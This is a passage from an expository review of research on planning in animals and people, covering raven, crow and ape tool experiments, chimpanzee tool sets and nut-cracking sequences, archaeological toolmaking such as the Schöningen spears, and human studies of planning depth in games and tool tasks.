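Lind simulated 500 animals going through roughly the same training and tests as the real ones. The simulated animals picked the useful object well above chance and seldom took the small treat. As in the real experiments, the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, because Kabadayi and Osvath had given their birds more training and had let them learn that the other objects were useless. The length of the delay made little difference, since learned values do not fade in the model. A simpler model, in which objects can't become rewarding in themselves, did not reproduce the results.

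The simulations did not match the experiments perfectly. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones, which Lind attributes to the real birds' rich experience of people, objects and experiments. Mulcahy and Call had also tried to rule out simple conditioning by testing new apes, which got the reward for coming back with the hook and did not have to use it. These apes brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted, a result Lind considers difficult to interpret. He concludes only that associative learning may explain both studies completely.

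In a reply to critics, Osvath and Kabadayi stood by their conclusion and defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn tendency to do the right thing. Lind points out that his simulated ravens would meet this definition. They would not meet the one given earlier, which requires the planner to simulate consequences. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to define planning, which another raven experiment of the same design wouldn't settle.

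*Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) reports that chimpanzees and orangutans can keep an object and later swap it for food, but it acknowledges the critics' point that the apes may have picked the object only because training had made it so rewarding. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (2018) addresses a different criticism. Apes in the earlier experiments often lost their tools and did nothing to keep them safe, although one might expect them to if they knew they would need the tools later. The orangutan in the 2018 paper did hang up its tool for later, but one animal's behaviour can't show what the other apes had in mind.

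Taylor and Suddendorf then joined researchers with a more generous view of animal minds to design a test that both sides would find fair. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, 2020) taught crows that a stick works with a tube, a stone with a platform box and a hook with a food dispenser. The crows also learned a timetable in which they saw an apparatus for one minute and then moved next door. Five minutes later they could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that they could return to the apparatus.

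The crows learned the timetable with only the tube. In the test they saw either the platform box or the dispenser, so the right choice was sometimes the stone and sometimes the hook. The other objects included a ball and a small piece of apple. A crow choosing by past rewards should have picked the stick, which had brought it the most food during training. A crow that guessed would have been right in two trials out of ten. Of the four crows that reached the test, one was right nine times, two seven times and one three times.

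These crows didn't just have a favourite tool, but they may have chosen by association rather than by planning. A crow that had learned to put stones in the platform box might think of stones when it saw the box, and still be thinking of them five minutes later, without expecting to use one. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely, though they can't completely rule it out. To test it, they suggest letting the crow see someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. A crow that was planning to use the stone should then settle for the apple.

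In one experiment, scrub-jays, which store food, behaved in a way that rewards during the test can't explain. *Time in mind* (2026) describes how eight jays learned that they would get breakfast if they woke up in one room but not if they woke up in another. They received only powdered food, which they couldn't store, until one evening the experimenters gave them whole pieces without warning. The jays hid about 16 pieces on average in the room without breakfast and about five in the other.

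The jays had only one such evening, so they could not have learned from the outcome. But jays store food naturally, and an inherited tendency to hide it where they have gone hungry would produce the same result. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports that Canada jays did not do the same, that critics dispute whether this and similar experiments demonstrate foresight, and that some of the results have failed to replicate.

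### Remembering what came first

An animal that plans several steps has to keep them in the right order. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) argue in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* that differences in how people and other animals recognise and remember information may limit everything that comes afterwards, including behaviour. On this view, many animals have trouble with long plans because they don't reliably remember whether A came before B.

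In the usual test of sequence memory, the animal has to press the left button if a screen turns blue and then yellow, and the right button if it turns yellow and then blue or shows the same colour twice. Human adults find this trivially easy. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) note in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* that bonobos had not learned it within 2,400 trials, and that capuchin monkeys in another study took between 820 and 2,520 trials to reach 90% correct.

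Reindl and colleagues suspected that the animals did badly because the order of the colours didn't mean anything, so they designed a task in which it did. An experimenter dropped food and a ball of paper towel into an upright tube. If the towel went in first, it blocked the tube and the food stayed there. If the food went in first, it fell through into a box and the animal couldn't have it. The chimpanzee, which couldn't see inside, could point to the tube or choose a smaller reward. A comparison group of chimpanzees got their food from a separate box, so the order was just as informative, but no longer because the towel blocked the tube.

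No chimpanzee passed within the planned 300 trials. One, Masindi, passed after 324 trials with the meaningful version, in which the towel kept the food in place. That is few trials compared with earlier studies, but still a lot. None of the chimpanzees with the other version finished the test, so Reindl and colleagues couldn't compare the two groups. All five chimpanzees with the meaningful version had got through the preliminary training, against two of five with the other, but with so few animals that difference could easily be chance. People did better when the order had a physical meaning, but for chimpanzees the evidence is essentially Masindi's result. Reindl and colleagues add that the task made heavy demands on self-control and short-term memory.

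In *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* (October 2026), Antoun, Murugan and colleagues reported on two macaques and Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with people through symbols. The animals learned to touch a rounded shape, then a squared one, then a pointed one. When people learn such a sequence and then see an in-between shape in the rounded one's place, they tend to judge it as rounded. The three animals' judgments did not depend on where the shape had appeared in the sequence. The experiment tests what animals infer from order more than whether they remember it, but it also shows how slowly they learn an arbitrary order of three items, even when all three are in view. Kanzi needed 4,570 trials over 137 sessions.

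By contrast, four of the apes in Leipzig got through a sequence of five sticks on their first attempt. They did not have to remember the order, because only the next stick was within reach at each point, whereas an animal working with coloured screens has to remember the sequence. An animal with a poor memory for order could therefore complete a long causal chain if each result showed it what to do next, but struggle with a much shorter sequence that it had to remember.

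### From individual animals to species

Martin-Ordas and colleagues put out only five sticks. Their experiment shows that these 12 apes could carry out a sequence of at least that length to get a slice of banana, but not whether they could have managed more. The apes had taken part in many other experiments over the years, so the result may not apply to apes without that experience.

A failure shows even less about what a species can do. Kenny, the crow who had 77 extra trials, ignored the sticks even when they stuck out of the tubes within reach of his beak. He may have disliked the tubes or just paid them no attention. Only four of the nine crows that started training with Boeckle and colleagues reached the test, and Kanzi was the only one of four bonobos to complete the training for the experiment with shapes. The animals that finish a study are those that tolerate the training and learn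 from it. People also fail tests like these. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, Martin-Ordas (2020) found that both young children and adults struggled to pick out two necessary tools before using either.

The minimum for planning depth is much lower than the minimum for plan length. If Gruber and colleagues are right, some crows plan two tool uses deep, choosing how to use one tool with the next tool use in mind. Only Julia's boxes might have required more depth. The five-stick problem could test planning depth if the experimenters hid each stage behind a screen and added a wrong stick at each of the four stages where the ape fetches a new one. An ape that guessed each time would then succeed only one time in 16.

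## Toolmaking in the wild and in the archaeological record

Making a hook or a spear takes many actions in the right order, but the maker may not have worked out that order beforehand. Spiders' webs, birds' nests and beavers' dams also take many actions in the right order, and animals can inherit much of what they need to build them. Some species of birds and insects build such uniform nests that biologists can identify the species from the nest. According to *The role of cognition in nesting*, some nesting behaviour may need no memory, learning or problem-solving.

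An animal can build a structure without picturing it finished, because each stage can trigger the next action. *Extended spider cognition* describes how spiders fill a surface with silk by walking over it and fixing new threads across the old ones. *Constructing living buildings* reviews computer models that reproduce the growth of a paper wasp's nest from a few rules about what the wasp finds where it is working. This resembles associative chaining, except that the links come from evolution instead of experience. A wasp that follows such rules may have a very long plan length and a planning depth of zero.

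Inherited behaviour can still be flexible. In *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?*, Gallo and Chittka (2018) revisited experiments that François Huber did about 200 years ago. Huber put glass between a growing honeycomb and the wall the bees were building towards, and the bees changed course before they reached the glass. They may have foreseen a problem, or they may have an inherited response to nearby glass. So an animal that adjusts its work to the circumstances may not be planning.

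### Crows that make hooks

As far as biologists know, New Caledonian crows are the only animals besides people that craft hooks. A crow picks a forked stem, removes the wood above and below the fork, and shapes what is left into a hook. Biologists used to think, from only 14 observations, that crows always did this in much the same way. In *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows*, Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues (2015) gave forked stems to 18 wild-caught crows, put food in deep holes, and recorded how the crows made 85 tools.

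The crows' methods of making hooked tools varied far more than expected. Some tools took two cuts to free from the stem, while others came away with a single pull. Ten of the crows also bent the shaft. The number of steps therefore differed between birds, and sometimes between tools made by the same bird.

Klump and colleagues then offered seven crows stems that ranged from green and flexible to woody and stiff. When a crow began by detaching the hook end, its next action was always a cut if the stem was soft and a pull if it was stiff. The crows were therefore not following a completely fixed routine, but they could have been reacting to how the stem felt in the beak, which takes no foresight.

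Crows inherit at least part of the skill. Haidle (2012) cites a study of inexperienced young crows raised in captivity, which found that probing with tools is innate but that crows learn which kind of tool to use. St Clair, Klump and colleagues (2016), in *Strong between‐site variation in New Caledonian crows’ use of hook‐tool‐making materials*, found that crows at one site make their hooks from a shrub that isn't native to the island. Crows about seven kilometres away seem to ignore the shrub and use the twigs of a tree. The birds can hardly have inherited a preference for a plant their ancestors never encountered. St Clair and colleagues think that differences in the local vegetation probably explain the pattern, but they don't know how a crow comes to prefer one plant.

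The crow's choice of a fork suggests planning more than any other step, because a fork is no good for catching insects until the crow has cut it to shape. But a crow that has made many hooks could have come to value forks through associative chaining, and watching experienced crows make tools can't rule this out.

### Tool sets at termite nests

Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo, use two tools to eat termites that live underground. For *The Complexity of Chimpanzee Tool-Use Behaviors*, Sanz and Morgan observed them directly and with remote cameras at the nests. A chimpanzee pushes a stout stick into the ground, often using a foot, to make a tunnel into the nest. It then feeds in a thin stem with a frayed tip and pulls out the termites. At nests above ground, it needs only the stem, although it sometimes clears a blocked hole with a twig first.

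Sanz and Morgan counted the kinds of behaviour chimpanzees used in each task. The average was 8.5 for underground nests and 3.5 for soaking up water with a leaf sponge. They counted dipping the sponge into the water and taking it out as one behaviour, while an earlier researcher had counted them as separate steps.

The tools a chimpanzee brings to the nest reveal more about its planning. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, reviewed about 25 hours of footage recorded at the nests over a year and noted where each tool came from.

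| Tool | Use | Times the chimpanzee brought it along |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing stem | Pulling out termites | 190 of 239 |
| Stout stick | Making a tunnel to an underground nest | 8 of 42 |
| Twig | Clearing a blocked hole in a nest above ground | 0 of 18 |

Planning would explain these differences. The stems are fragile, and nearly all come from one or two species of herb that may not grow beside the nest. The sticks last for weeks or months, so there is often one at the nest already. Almost any twig will clear a hole. No chimpanzee brought a stout stick to a nest above ground, where it would have been useless. Musgrave and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees plan to visit a particular type of nest.

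Sanz and Morgan had reported that chimpanzees often brought both tools to underground nests, but Musgrave and colleagues saw this only seven times. A chimpanzee that brings only the stem may be planning just as well, because the stem is useless until there is a tunnel. It has fetched the tool for the second stage before starting the first, which the two dolphins in the last section never did. If the chimpanzee does this because it foresees both stages, it is planning two tool uses ahead.

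But the cameras covered only a small area, and often couldn't show whether the chimpanzee had seen the nest before it picked the stem. Musgrave and colleagues point out that chimpanzees at Goualougo also carry tools between nests, and often visit several nests in a day, each out of sight of the others. This makes it less likely that they only start making tools when they see a nest.

Habit is harder to rule out. Young chimpanzees at Goualougo can fish for termites before they are three, but don't make brush-tipped stems until about four and keep learning to use tool sets into adolescence. An adult that sets out with a stem has had years of practice. Adults and adolescents brought their own stem 85% of the time, compared with 61% for juveniles, which could mean that foresight develops with age or that the habit gets stronger.

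Chimpanzees seem to improvise more when they collect honey. Sanz and Morgan watched a young female pound a beehive with a large club, then make a shorter one and alternate between the two. She didn't fetch a thin twig for dipping until later. Sanz and Morgan think that chimpanzees choose their honey tools in response to the particular hive, which sounds more like online planning than preplanning.

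### Patterns in nut-cracking

Researchers can also look for signs of planning in the order of an animal's actions. If a chimpanzee only chains, each action should depend mainly on the one before, and the link between two actions should fade quickly as more actions come between them. If it works through subtasks, actions that are far apart can still be closely linked. For example, someone who grasps a door handle and finds the door locked will unlock it before turning the handle.

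Howard-Spink, Hayashi and colleagues, in *Nonadjacent dependencies and sequential structure of chimpanzee action*, looked for such links in footage of wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea. The chimpanzees were cracking nuts in a forest clearing, with nuts and stones that researchers had put there. The analysis covered eight animals, 303 nuts and 8,261 actions. It measured the mutual information between actions *n* places apart:

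*I*(*n*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about an action, *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the action *n* places later, and *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the uncertainty about the pair. If knowing one action doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the other, *I*(*n*) is zero.

For each chimpanzee, Howard-Spink and colleagues also simulated 100 sequences in which each action depended only on the one before (a Markov model). Six of the eight chimpanzees had links between actions that were further apart than in their simulations. But this could be because chimpanzees repeat actions, such as hitting a nut many times. When the researchers counted each run of repeated actions as one action, three chimpanzees, all of them among the six adults in the study, still had longer links than the simulations. Their links extended over 16 to 26 actions.

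That is a long way, given that these three chimpanzees used only about 14 to 22 actions per nut, even counting repeats. Some of the links must therefore run from one nut to the next. Those links could arise without the chimpanzees thinking about the next nut. The researchers supplied two kinds of nuts, and if one kind needs different handling, working through a pile of both will produce links between distant actions.

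Howard-Spink and colleagues also examined how the links between actions weaken with distance. Mutual information should fall exponentially in a Markov sequence, but more slowly at long distances, following a power law, if the sequence is made of nested subtasks. The best-fitting curve included a power law for seven of the eight chimpanzees, or five when repeats counted as one action. The analysis suggests that the animals whose data fitted a mixture of both curves string together short routines of two to eight actions and arrange these into longer sequences.

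However, this method often detects nesting where there is none. About 41% of the simulated Markov sequences without repeats were also best fitted by a curve with a power law. If each of eight chimpanzees had a 41% chance of a false positive, five or more would have one about 18% of the time. The evidence for nested subtasks is therefore weaker than the evidence that some adults do more than link each action to the one before. Neither finding would prove foresight, because an animal could learn short routines and their order from experience.

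### Counting the way from hunger to food

Haidle measures how far a toolmaker has to move away from a need in order to satisfy it, which she calls the problem-solution distance. The distance is almost zero when an ape eats fruit straight from the tree, and greater when it wants termites, because it has to deal with sticks and stems first.

She draws each case as a diagram that begins with a need, such as hunger, and ends when that need is met. Diamonds stand for the need and the problems it leads to, such as the lack of a tool, and numbered squares stand for single steps. Dashed boxes group the steps into phases. Each phase leads to an intermediate result, and the toolmaker has to restart it from the beginning if something interrupts it. Coloured bars show what the toolmaker has to attend to, including its own need, the food and every tool.

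In her diagram of the termite hunt, the chimpanzee finds a suitable plant, detaches a stem, trims and frays it, and carries it to the nest. There it picks a stout stick, pushes it into the ground and inspects it, then fishes with the stem and eats. The hunt takes nine steps in seven phases, and the chimpanzee has to attend to four things: itself, the nest, the stick and the stem.

In Haidle's diagram of the crow, making a hook also takes nine steps, but only five phases, because all the cutting and shaping belongs to one phase. Haidle writes that only chimpanzees, bonobos and humans show tool behaviour with five or more phases, which conflicts with the five phases in her crow diagram.

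Her example of early human toolmaking is a wooden hunting spear. Archaeologists found seven spruce spears at Schöningen in Germany, each about two metres long, which Haidle dates to between 300,000 and 400,000 years ago. Going by modern attempts to copy a similar weapon, making one took around five hours, not counting the stone tools needed for the job. Haidle's reconstruction includes those tools and runs to 29 phases:

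- **Phases 1 to 7:** find two hammer stones and some stone to work, shape a handaxe, and take everything back to camp.
- **Phases 8 to 13:** look for a suitable tree without success, go out again, fell a tree, rough out the spear and bring it back.
- **Phases 14 to 19:** strike a sharp flake and trim the stumps of the branches, strike another and remove the bark, then strike a third and carve the point.
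- **Phases 20 to 29:** go on one hunt that fails and one that succeeds, skin the animal, resharpen the handaxe, butcher the animal, eat, and carry the rest home.

| | Crow's hook | Chimpanzee's termite tools | Schöningen spear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| Things to attend to | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Longest chain of things that act on one another | 3 (crow, hook, insect) | 3 (ape, stick, nest) | 5 (maker, hammer stone, handaxe, spear, prey) |

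The number of phases depends a good deal on which events Haidle includes. Without the two failed trips, there would be 24. She found a similar problem in a 1996 study by Frédéric Joulian, which suggested that cracking nuts might be slightly more complex than making a simple stone chopper. Joulian followed the nut until the chimpanzee ate it, but stopped following the chopper before anyone ate the meat. When Haidle extended the chopper sequence to the meal, it had seven phases, while nut-cracking had six.

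The last row of the table depends less on such choices. The chimpanzee's stick and stem both act on the nest, but neither acts on the other. The hammer stone shapes the handaxe, the handaxe shapes the spear, and the spear kills the prey. Wild animals rarely if ever use a tool to make another tool. Captive apes and crows use tools to fetch other tools, as the last section described, but they don't change the tool they fetch.

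### Did anyone think of all 29 phases?

Haidle's diagrams show the steps a toolmaker had to take, which mostly measures plan length, but not how many of those steps the toolmaker foresaw. In one of her examples, a chimpanzee failed to get honey with a thin probe, then used a heavy chisel, a lighter chisel, an awl and finally several probes. The chimpanzee could have foreseen the need for all these tools, but Haidle thinks it more likely that it chose a new tool each time the last one had done what it could. If so, it followed several short chains with the same goal rather than one long chain.

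Haidle also doesn't believe that the spear maker went through 29 phases with a particular meal in mind, since the meal could be days away. She explains that people had begun to make tools without an immediate need for them. Someone who already owned a handaxe and a hammer stone could start work on the spear at the tree. A finished tool then works much like a stored routine in a planning program, because the toolmaker can use it without going back over the steps that produced it. The planning depth at any one moment could be quite small, but the planning horizon would be long, since people were preparing for needs they didn't have yet. Haidle sees the beginnings of this more than two million years ago, when early toolmakers carried stone and tools from place to place.

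Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist, and Marlize Lombard, an archaeologist, argue that toolmaking and human reasoning about causes evolved together, each encouraging the other. They think apes understand causes mostly as actions, their own or another animal's, while people can also think about forces that act far away or much later, with nobody there to exert them.

The argument by Gärdenfors and Lombard starts from the way a tool extends the body. In one experiment they cite, animals learned to grasp things with ordinary pliers and with reversed ones, which close when the hand opens. Some of the animals' brain cells responded to what the tips of the pliers were doing, whichever way the hand moved. A thrown spear extends the body further, because it acts after leaving the hand. The two researchers suggest that a thrower who thinks of the force as being in the spear will throw better and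 will find it easier to apply the idea to other things. A bow stores force in bent wood before releasing it. A hunter using a poisoned arrow may have to follow the animal for days before the poison works. People who could reason about such causes would make better weapons, and using the weapons would in turn favour people who reasoned well.

As evidence that apes lack this understanding, they describe chimpanzees that crack one kind of nut with stones but open another hard food with their teeth, and sometimes break a tooth. New Caledonian crows may be an exception. In one experiment, crows watched a fan blow on two hanging objects and picked the heavier one 73% of the time.

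The theory is plausible but hard to test with old tools. Gärdenfors and Lombard admit that nobody can really date the stages of reasoning they propose. They infer how early people thought from the tools they made, so the same tools can't independently confirm that the thinking and the toolmaking evolved together.

### Solutions that nobody worked out

A more serious problem is that people learn from each other. A group can build up a long procedure over many generations, with each person making one small improvement and copying the rest. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and four options at each step. Someone who had to find the whole sequence at once would face 4²⁰ possibilities, or about a trillion. If each generation adds one step and can tell whether it helped, the group needs at most 80 trials, and nobody needs to plan more than one step ahead. This only works if the unfinished versions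 are useful too, but many are, such as a sharpened stick, which is a weapon even without a stone point.

The glue that held stone points to their shafts could have developed this way. Archaeologists have found traces of ochre, a red mineral, on the parts of southern African stone tools that would have been inside the handle. Haidle describes experiments by the archaeologist Lyn Wadley, who found that resin alone made a brittle glue. Adding ochre made it much stronger, and drying the joint near a fire for three to four hours gave the best results. A toolmaker who added ochre because everyone did would get glue just as strong as one who knew what the ochre was for.

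Some researchers, including Joseph Henrich, think people made such substances by following customary recipes without much reflection. Gärdenfors and Lombard disagree, pointing to San hunters in Namibia, whose recipes for arrow poison differ from hunter to hunter and who adjust the ingredients as they work. This is good evidence that these hunters understand what they are doing, but it doesn't show that any of them could have invented the poison alone, and we can infer little from it about people who lived 50,000 years ago.

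Chimpanzees may also benefit from what others have learned. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a comparison in which tools passed from experienced chimpanzees to young ones up to five to eight times as often at Goualougo as at Gombe in Tanzania, where termite fishing is simpler. A young chimpanzee that starts with its mother's finished stem can learn what the stem is for before it has to make one, so its skill may depend more on its mother than on its own planning.

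### What a fair test would need

An experimenter can test whether someone understands a procedure by changing the conditions so that it no longer works. In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd asked schoolchildren to throw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Water bends light, so the target wasn't quite where it seemed to be. Judd had explained this to some of the children, but at first they did no better than the others. When he reduced the depth to four inches, the children who had heard the explanation did far better.

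A toolmaking test could use the same idea. New materials would prevent the animal from repeating a familiar series of cuts. Klump and colleagues partly did this by varying the stiffness of the stems, but crows in the wild probably meet both soft and stiff stems. Without a demonstration, the animal couldn't copy a solution. It could still inherit one, as young crows inherit probing, so the task should also require a tool that the species doesn't make in nature. The food and the place where the animal will use the tool should be out of sight while it works, so that they can't prompt each step. Gruber and colleagues hid the parts of their problem from the crows, but gave them ready-made tools.

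One experiment could combine these conditions. The experimenter shows an animal one of two devices, either one that needs a long thin tool or one that needs a short thick tool. In another room, the animal then gets a single piece of unfamiliar material, and its first cut determines which of the two tools it can still make. Each animal gets only one trial, so it can't learn from the result. If ten animals all guessed, nine or more would choose correctly only about 1% of the time. The animals would need some practice cutting the material beforehand, but not with either device.

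Success would show that the animals were thinking ahead to using the tool, not only to making the cut. Failure would be harder to interpret. Musgrave and colleagues mention an experiment in which apes needed at least eight tools for a later task but made fewer than two on average. An ape might foresee a task without foreseeing how many tools it will take. Most people today would probably struggle to make a good spear, including the stone tools needed for it, if nobody had ever shown them how.

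An experimenter can instead test living people by changing one part of a recipe. Someone who knows what ochre does should leave it out if the resin is already tough enough, while someone who only knows the recipe will probably put it in. Archaeologists can't run this test, but they can look for places where the usual material was missing and people used something else. Even then, the remains could look much the same whether a group found the substitute by trial and error over two centuries or one person worked it out in an afternoon.

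## Experiments with people

Psychologists can explain a task to people, which saves much of the training that apes and crows need. They can also ask people what they were thinking. But it is still hard to measure how far ahead someone planned, and most estimates are only a few steps.

### What chess players see

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, some of them among the best in the world, to think aloud while they chose a move. The strongest players didn't look much further ahead than good club players, but they thought about better moves. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces stood on random squares. The master apparently recognised familiar groups of pieces, and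 a player who recognises a position may also know what kind of move suits it.

Later researchers tried to measure how far players look ahead. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classical studies in which top players looked between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, and between 6.8 and 9.1 at most. It also cites a study in which grandmasters looked 13.8 moves ahead on average. The choice of positions may explain some of the gap, since a player can easily follow a long line when every reply is forced. Thinking aloud is also an imperfect measure, because players may not mention moves they consider only briefly.

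### Estimating depth from moves

A newer method is to infer planning depth from the moves people make. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so nobody can play it from memory.

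The researchers wrote a program that plays the way they think people do. It quickly scores each position by counting certain patterns of pieces, giving some more weight than others. It then searches ahead, repeatedly extending whichever line looks best and dropping moves with low scores. Suppose Black has two promising moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The program looks further into the first, finds a reply by White that would lower its score to 0.3, and turns to the second. To make humanlike mistakes possible, the program also skips some patterns at random and adds random errors to its scores.

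Fitting the program to a player means adjusting its settings to maximize the probability it gives to the moves that player made. The settings include the size of the search, the weight of each pattern and the chance of overlooking one. A single move is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over many moves. If a deep search gives each of a player's moves a probability of 30% on average and a shallow search gives it 20%, then after 20 moves the player's choices are about 3,300 times more probable under the deep search (1.5²⁰). Planning depth is the length of the best line the fitted program has found when it stops searching. It includes the opponent's replies, so a depth of six means three moves by each side.

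The program predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. When people who knew the game watched short clips and tried to tell the program's play from human play, they were right only 55% of the time. The squares the program considered roughly matched those the players looked at.

Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated depth rose from roughly five moves to six, although they also played faster. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The gain from deeper planning alone would give a score of only about 55%. Among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, depth also rose by a little under one move over 100 games.

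When the researchers raised the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds per move, estimated planning depth rose by only about 0.6 of a move. The players didn't get any stronger, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

The increase with practice is more trustworthy than the depth itself. Players said they looked less far ahead than the program's four to six moves, and some earlier studies of other tasks also found lower numbers. One reason is that the program stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice of move is settled. A version that stops once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower depths, but they still increase with practice. The later moves in a line are also vaguer than the first few, because errors in the scores accumulate. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes how researchers use neural networks to find ways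 of improving the program.

These results are consistent with both recognition and search playing a role. In a memory test, better players were especially good at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that someone who sees these patterns clearly can judge more positions per second and therefore search deeper. They expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess, where there are many patterns and they are less obvious. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, welcome the study as a contribution to a debate that psychologists have not settled.

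People with hours of practice also plan about five steps ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of such an experienced player with an "intuitive gamer" model, which searches less deeply and judges positions more simply. It finds that people thinking about an unfamiliar game behave more like the intuitive gamer.

### Where people stop looking

People can save effort by dropping some options early, but they sometimes drop the wrong ones. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) found that people planning a sequence of choices stopped evaluating it when they reached a large loss. Suppose one route loses 100 points and then gains 160, while another gains only 20. Someone who stops at the loss will choose the second route and end up 40 points worse off.

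People in the experiment kept doing this even when it was clearly a bad strategy. It went beyond ordinary loss aversion, in which a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse person may still count the 160 points, but a person who stops at the loss never considers them. Huys and colleagues describe the response as a reflex. If it also occurs outside the laboratory, it would seriously hinder long projects, many of which start with a large expense.

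People also rely on habit for the later part of a plan, like the chooser described earlier that simulates *k* steps and then uses learned values. Keramati and colleagues tested this with a three-stage game. The player first picks one of two pictures. Each picture leads to its usual second screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30% of the time. The player then picks again, and another draw with the same odds determines which of four final pictures comes up. Only one of the four hides a point, which stays there for about five rounds before moving.

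A player's first choice after winning a point shows how far ahead they are looking. Suppose someone picks the red picture and reaches the screen it usually leads to, but an unlikely draw then takes them to the final picture that wins the point. That final picture is easier to reach from the other screen, so a full planner will start with the green picture next time. A player who looks one step ahead and then relies on habit only remembers that this screen led to a point, so they will pick red again. A player who relies on habit alone repeats any first choice that won.

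| Draws in the winning round | Full planner | One step, then habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both usual | Same first choice | Same | Same |
| Usual, then unlikely | Other first choice | Same | Same |
| Unlikely, then usual | Other first choice | Other | Same |
| Both unlikely | Same first choice | Other | Same |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and planning one step before relying on habit explained the first choices best. The group with less time used the shallower method more. The best explanation didn't include habit alone, so even the people with 0.7 seconds looked at least one step ahead. The game has only two choices to plan, so it can't show whether people can plan further.

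Eluchans and colleagues used problems that require between one and eight steps of planning. On a phone, people traced a path through a grid to collect all the "gems" without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved the easy problems but led to a dead end in others, where a planner had to consider up to eight gems together. The researchers compared how many gems each person collected before first turning back with the results of eight computer planners that looked between one and eight gems ahead.

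For each group of problems, the planner with just enough depth to solve them was most often the best match for people. People therefore seem to plan further ahead when the problem demands it, at least when they can see the whole grid. Because a gem can be several points away, planning eight gems ahead can also take more steps than planning eight moves ahead in a board game.

But some of this apparent depth could come from a simpler strategy. The computer planners all took the shortest path to the gems they were considering, while people preferred points with many onward connections, even when this meant a detour. Someone who stays near such points will avoid some dead ends without foreseeing them. Also, when Eluchans and colleagues let the computer planners make occasional random moves, adjusting the depth to the problem explained people's paths no better than always looking eight gems ahead.

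### Choosing two tools before using either

The experiments above used games on a board or screen. Martin-Ordas gave children a physical problem modelled on the two-tool termite fishing of the Goualougo chimpanzees. A small bucket of stickers stood at the bottom of a clear tube with strong foil over the top. To get the stickers, a child had to pierce the foil with a pointed stick and then lift out the bucket with a hook. Two useless strips of paper lay beside these tools. The tools were in the same room as the tube for half of the children and next door for the rest.

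In two experiments with 122 children aged four and five, no more than 13% of any group picked both tools before they started. Yet the five-year-olds in the first experiment could solve the problem one step at a time. All of them got the stickers within four attempts, and most of those who began with the pointed stick then chose the hook.

Adults, who got chocolates instead of stickers, also had trouble. When the tube was in view, 67% picked the right two tools before using either, but only 27% did when it was in another room. All of them got the chocolates in the end. They could go back for another tool, so they had little reason to think hard beforehand. In a further experiment, Martin-Ordas told adults that they could choose only once, and 46% then got it right with the tube out of sight. (The paper gives conflicting figures for adults who could see the tube.)

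These percentages probably understate how well adults can plan. Some took only the hook and tried to get through the foil with it, so they may have foreseen both steps but misjudged what the hook could do. Others took all four tools, which counted as a failure but is sensible for anyone unsure which ones they will need. Martin-Ordas concludes that adults are selective planners, who can plan but don't always bother to.

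### Joining one cause to the next

A planner has to connect the result of each action with what that result will cause. People don't always make this connection, even when they know every link. *Causal networks or causal islands?* (Johnson and Ahn, 2015) tested this with short chains of everyday events. In one, Allison exercised, became thirsty and drank a bottle of water. People agreed that exercising made her thirsty, that thirst made her drink, and that exercising caused her to drink. In another, Brad drank a glass of wine, fell asleep and had a dream. People accepted both links but denied that the wine caused the dream.

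The links in the chains that people doubted were as strong as those in the chains they accepted. Unreliable links can be a good reason to doubt a whole chain, but they don't explain this result. Johnson and Ahn conclude that people store causal knowledge in separate "islands". For example, exercise, thirst and drinking belong to one familiar story, while wine and dreams belong to separate ones.

A person who denies that the wine caused the dream may still be able to trace the connection. Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, told people about a school class in which girls got high marks in gymnastics and boys got low ones. (Half of the participants instead read about athletics, where the boys did better.) Participants who then learned that girls were more agile still considered gender crucial to the marks. Those who learned that the teacher liked girls better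 considered gender less important than before, although they knew that it determined whom the teacher liked. A second experiment found the same effect only when the person in the middle of the chain was doing something wrong. People's answers therefore partly reflect what they consider a good explanation, or whom they would blame.

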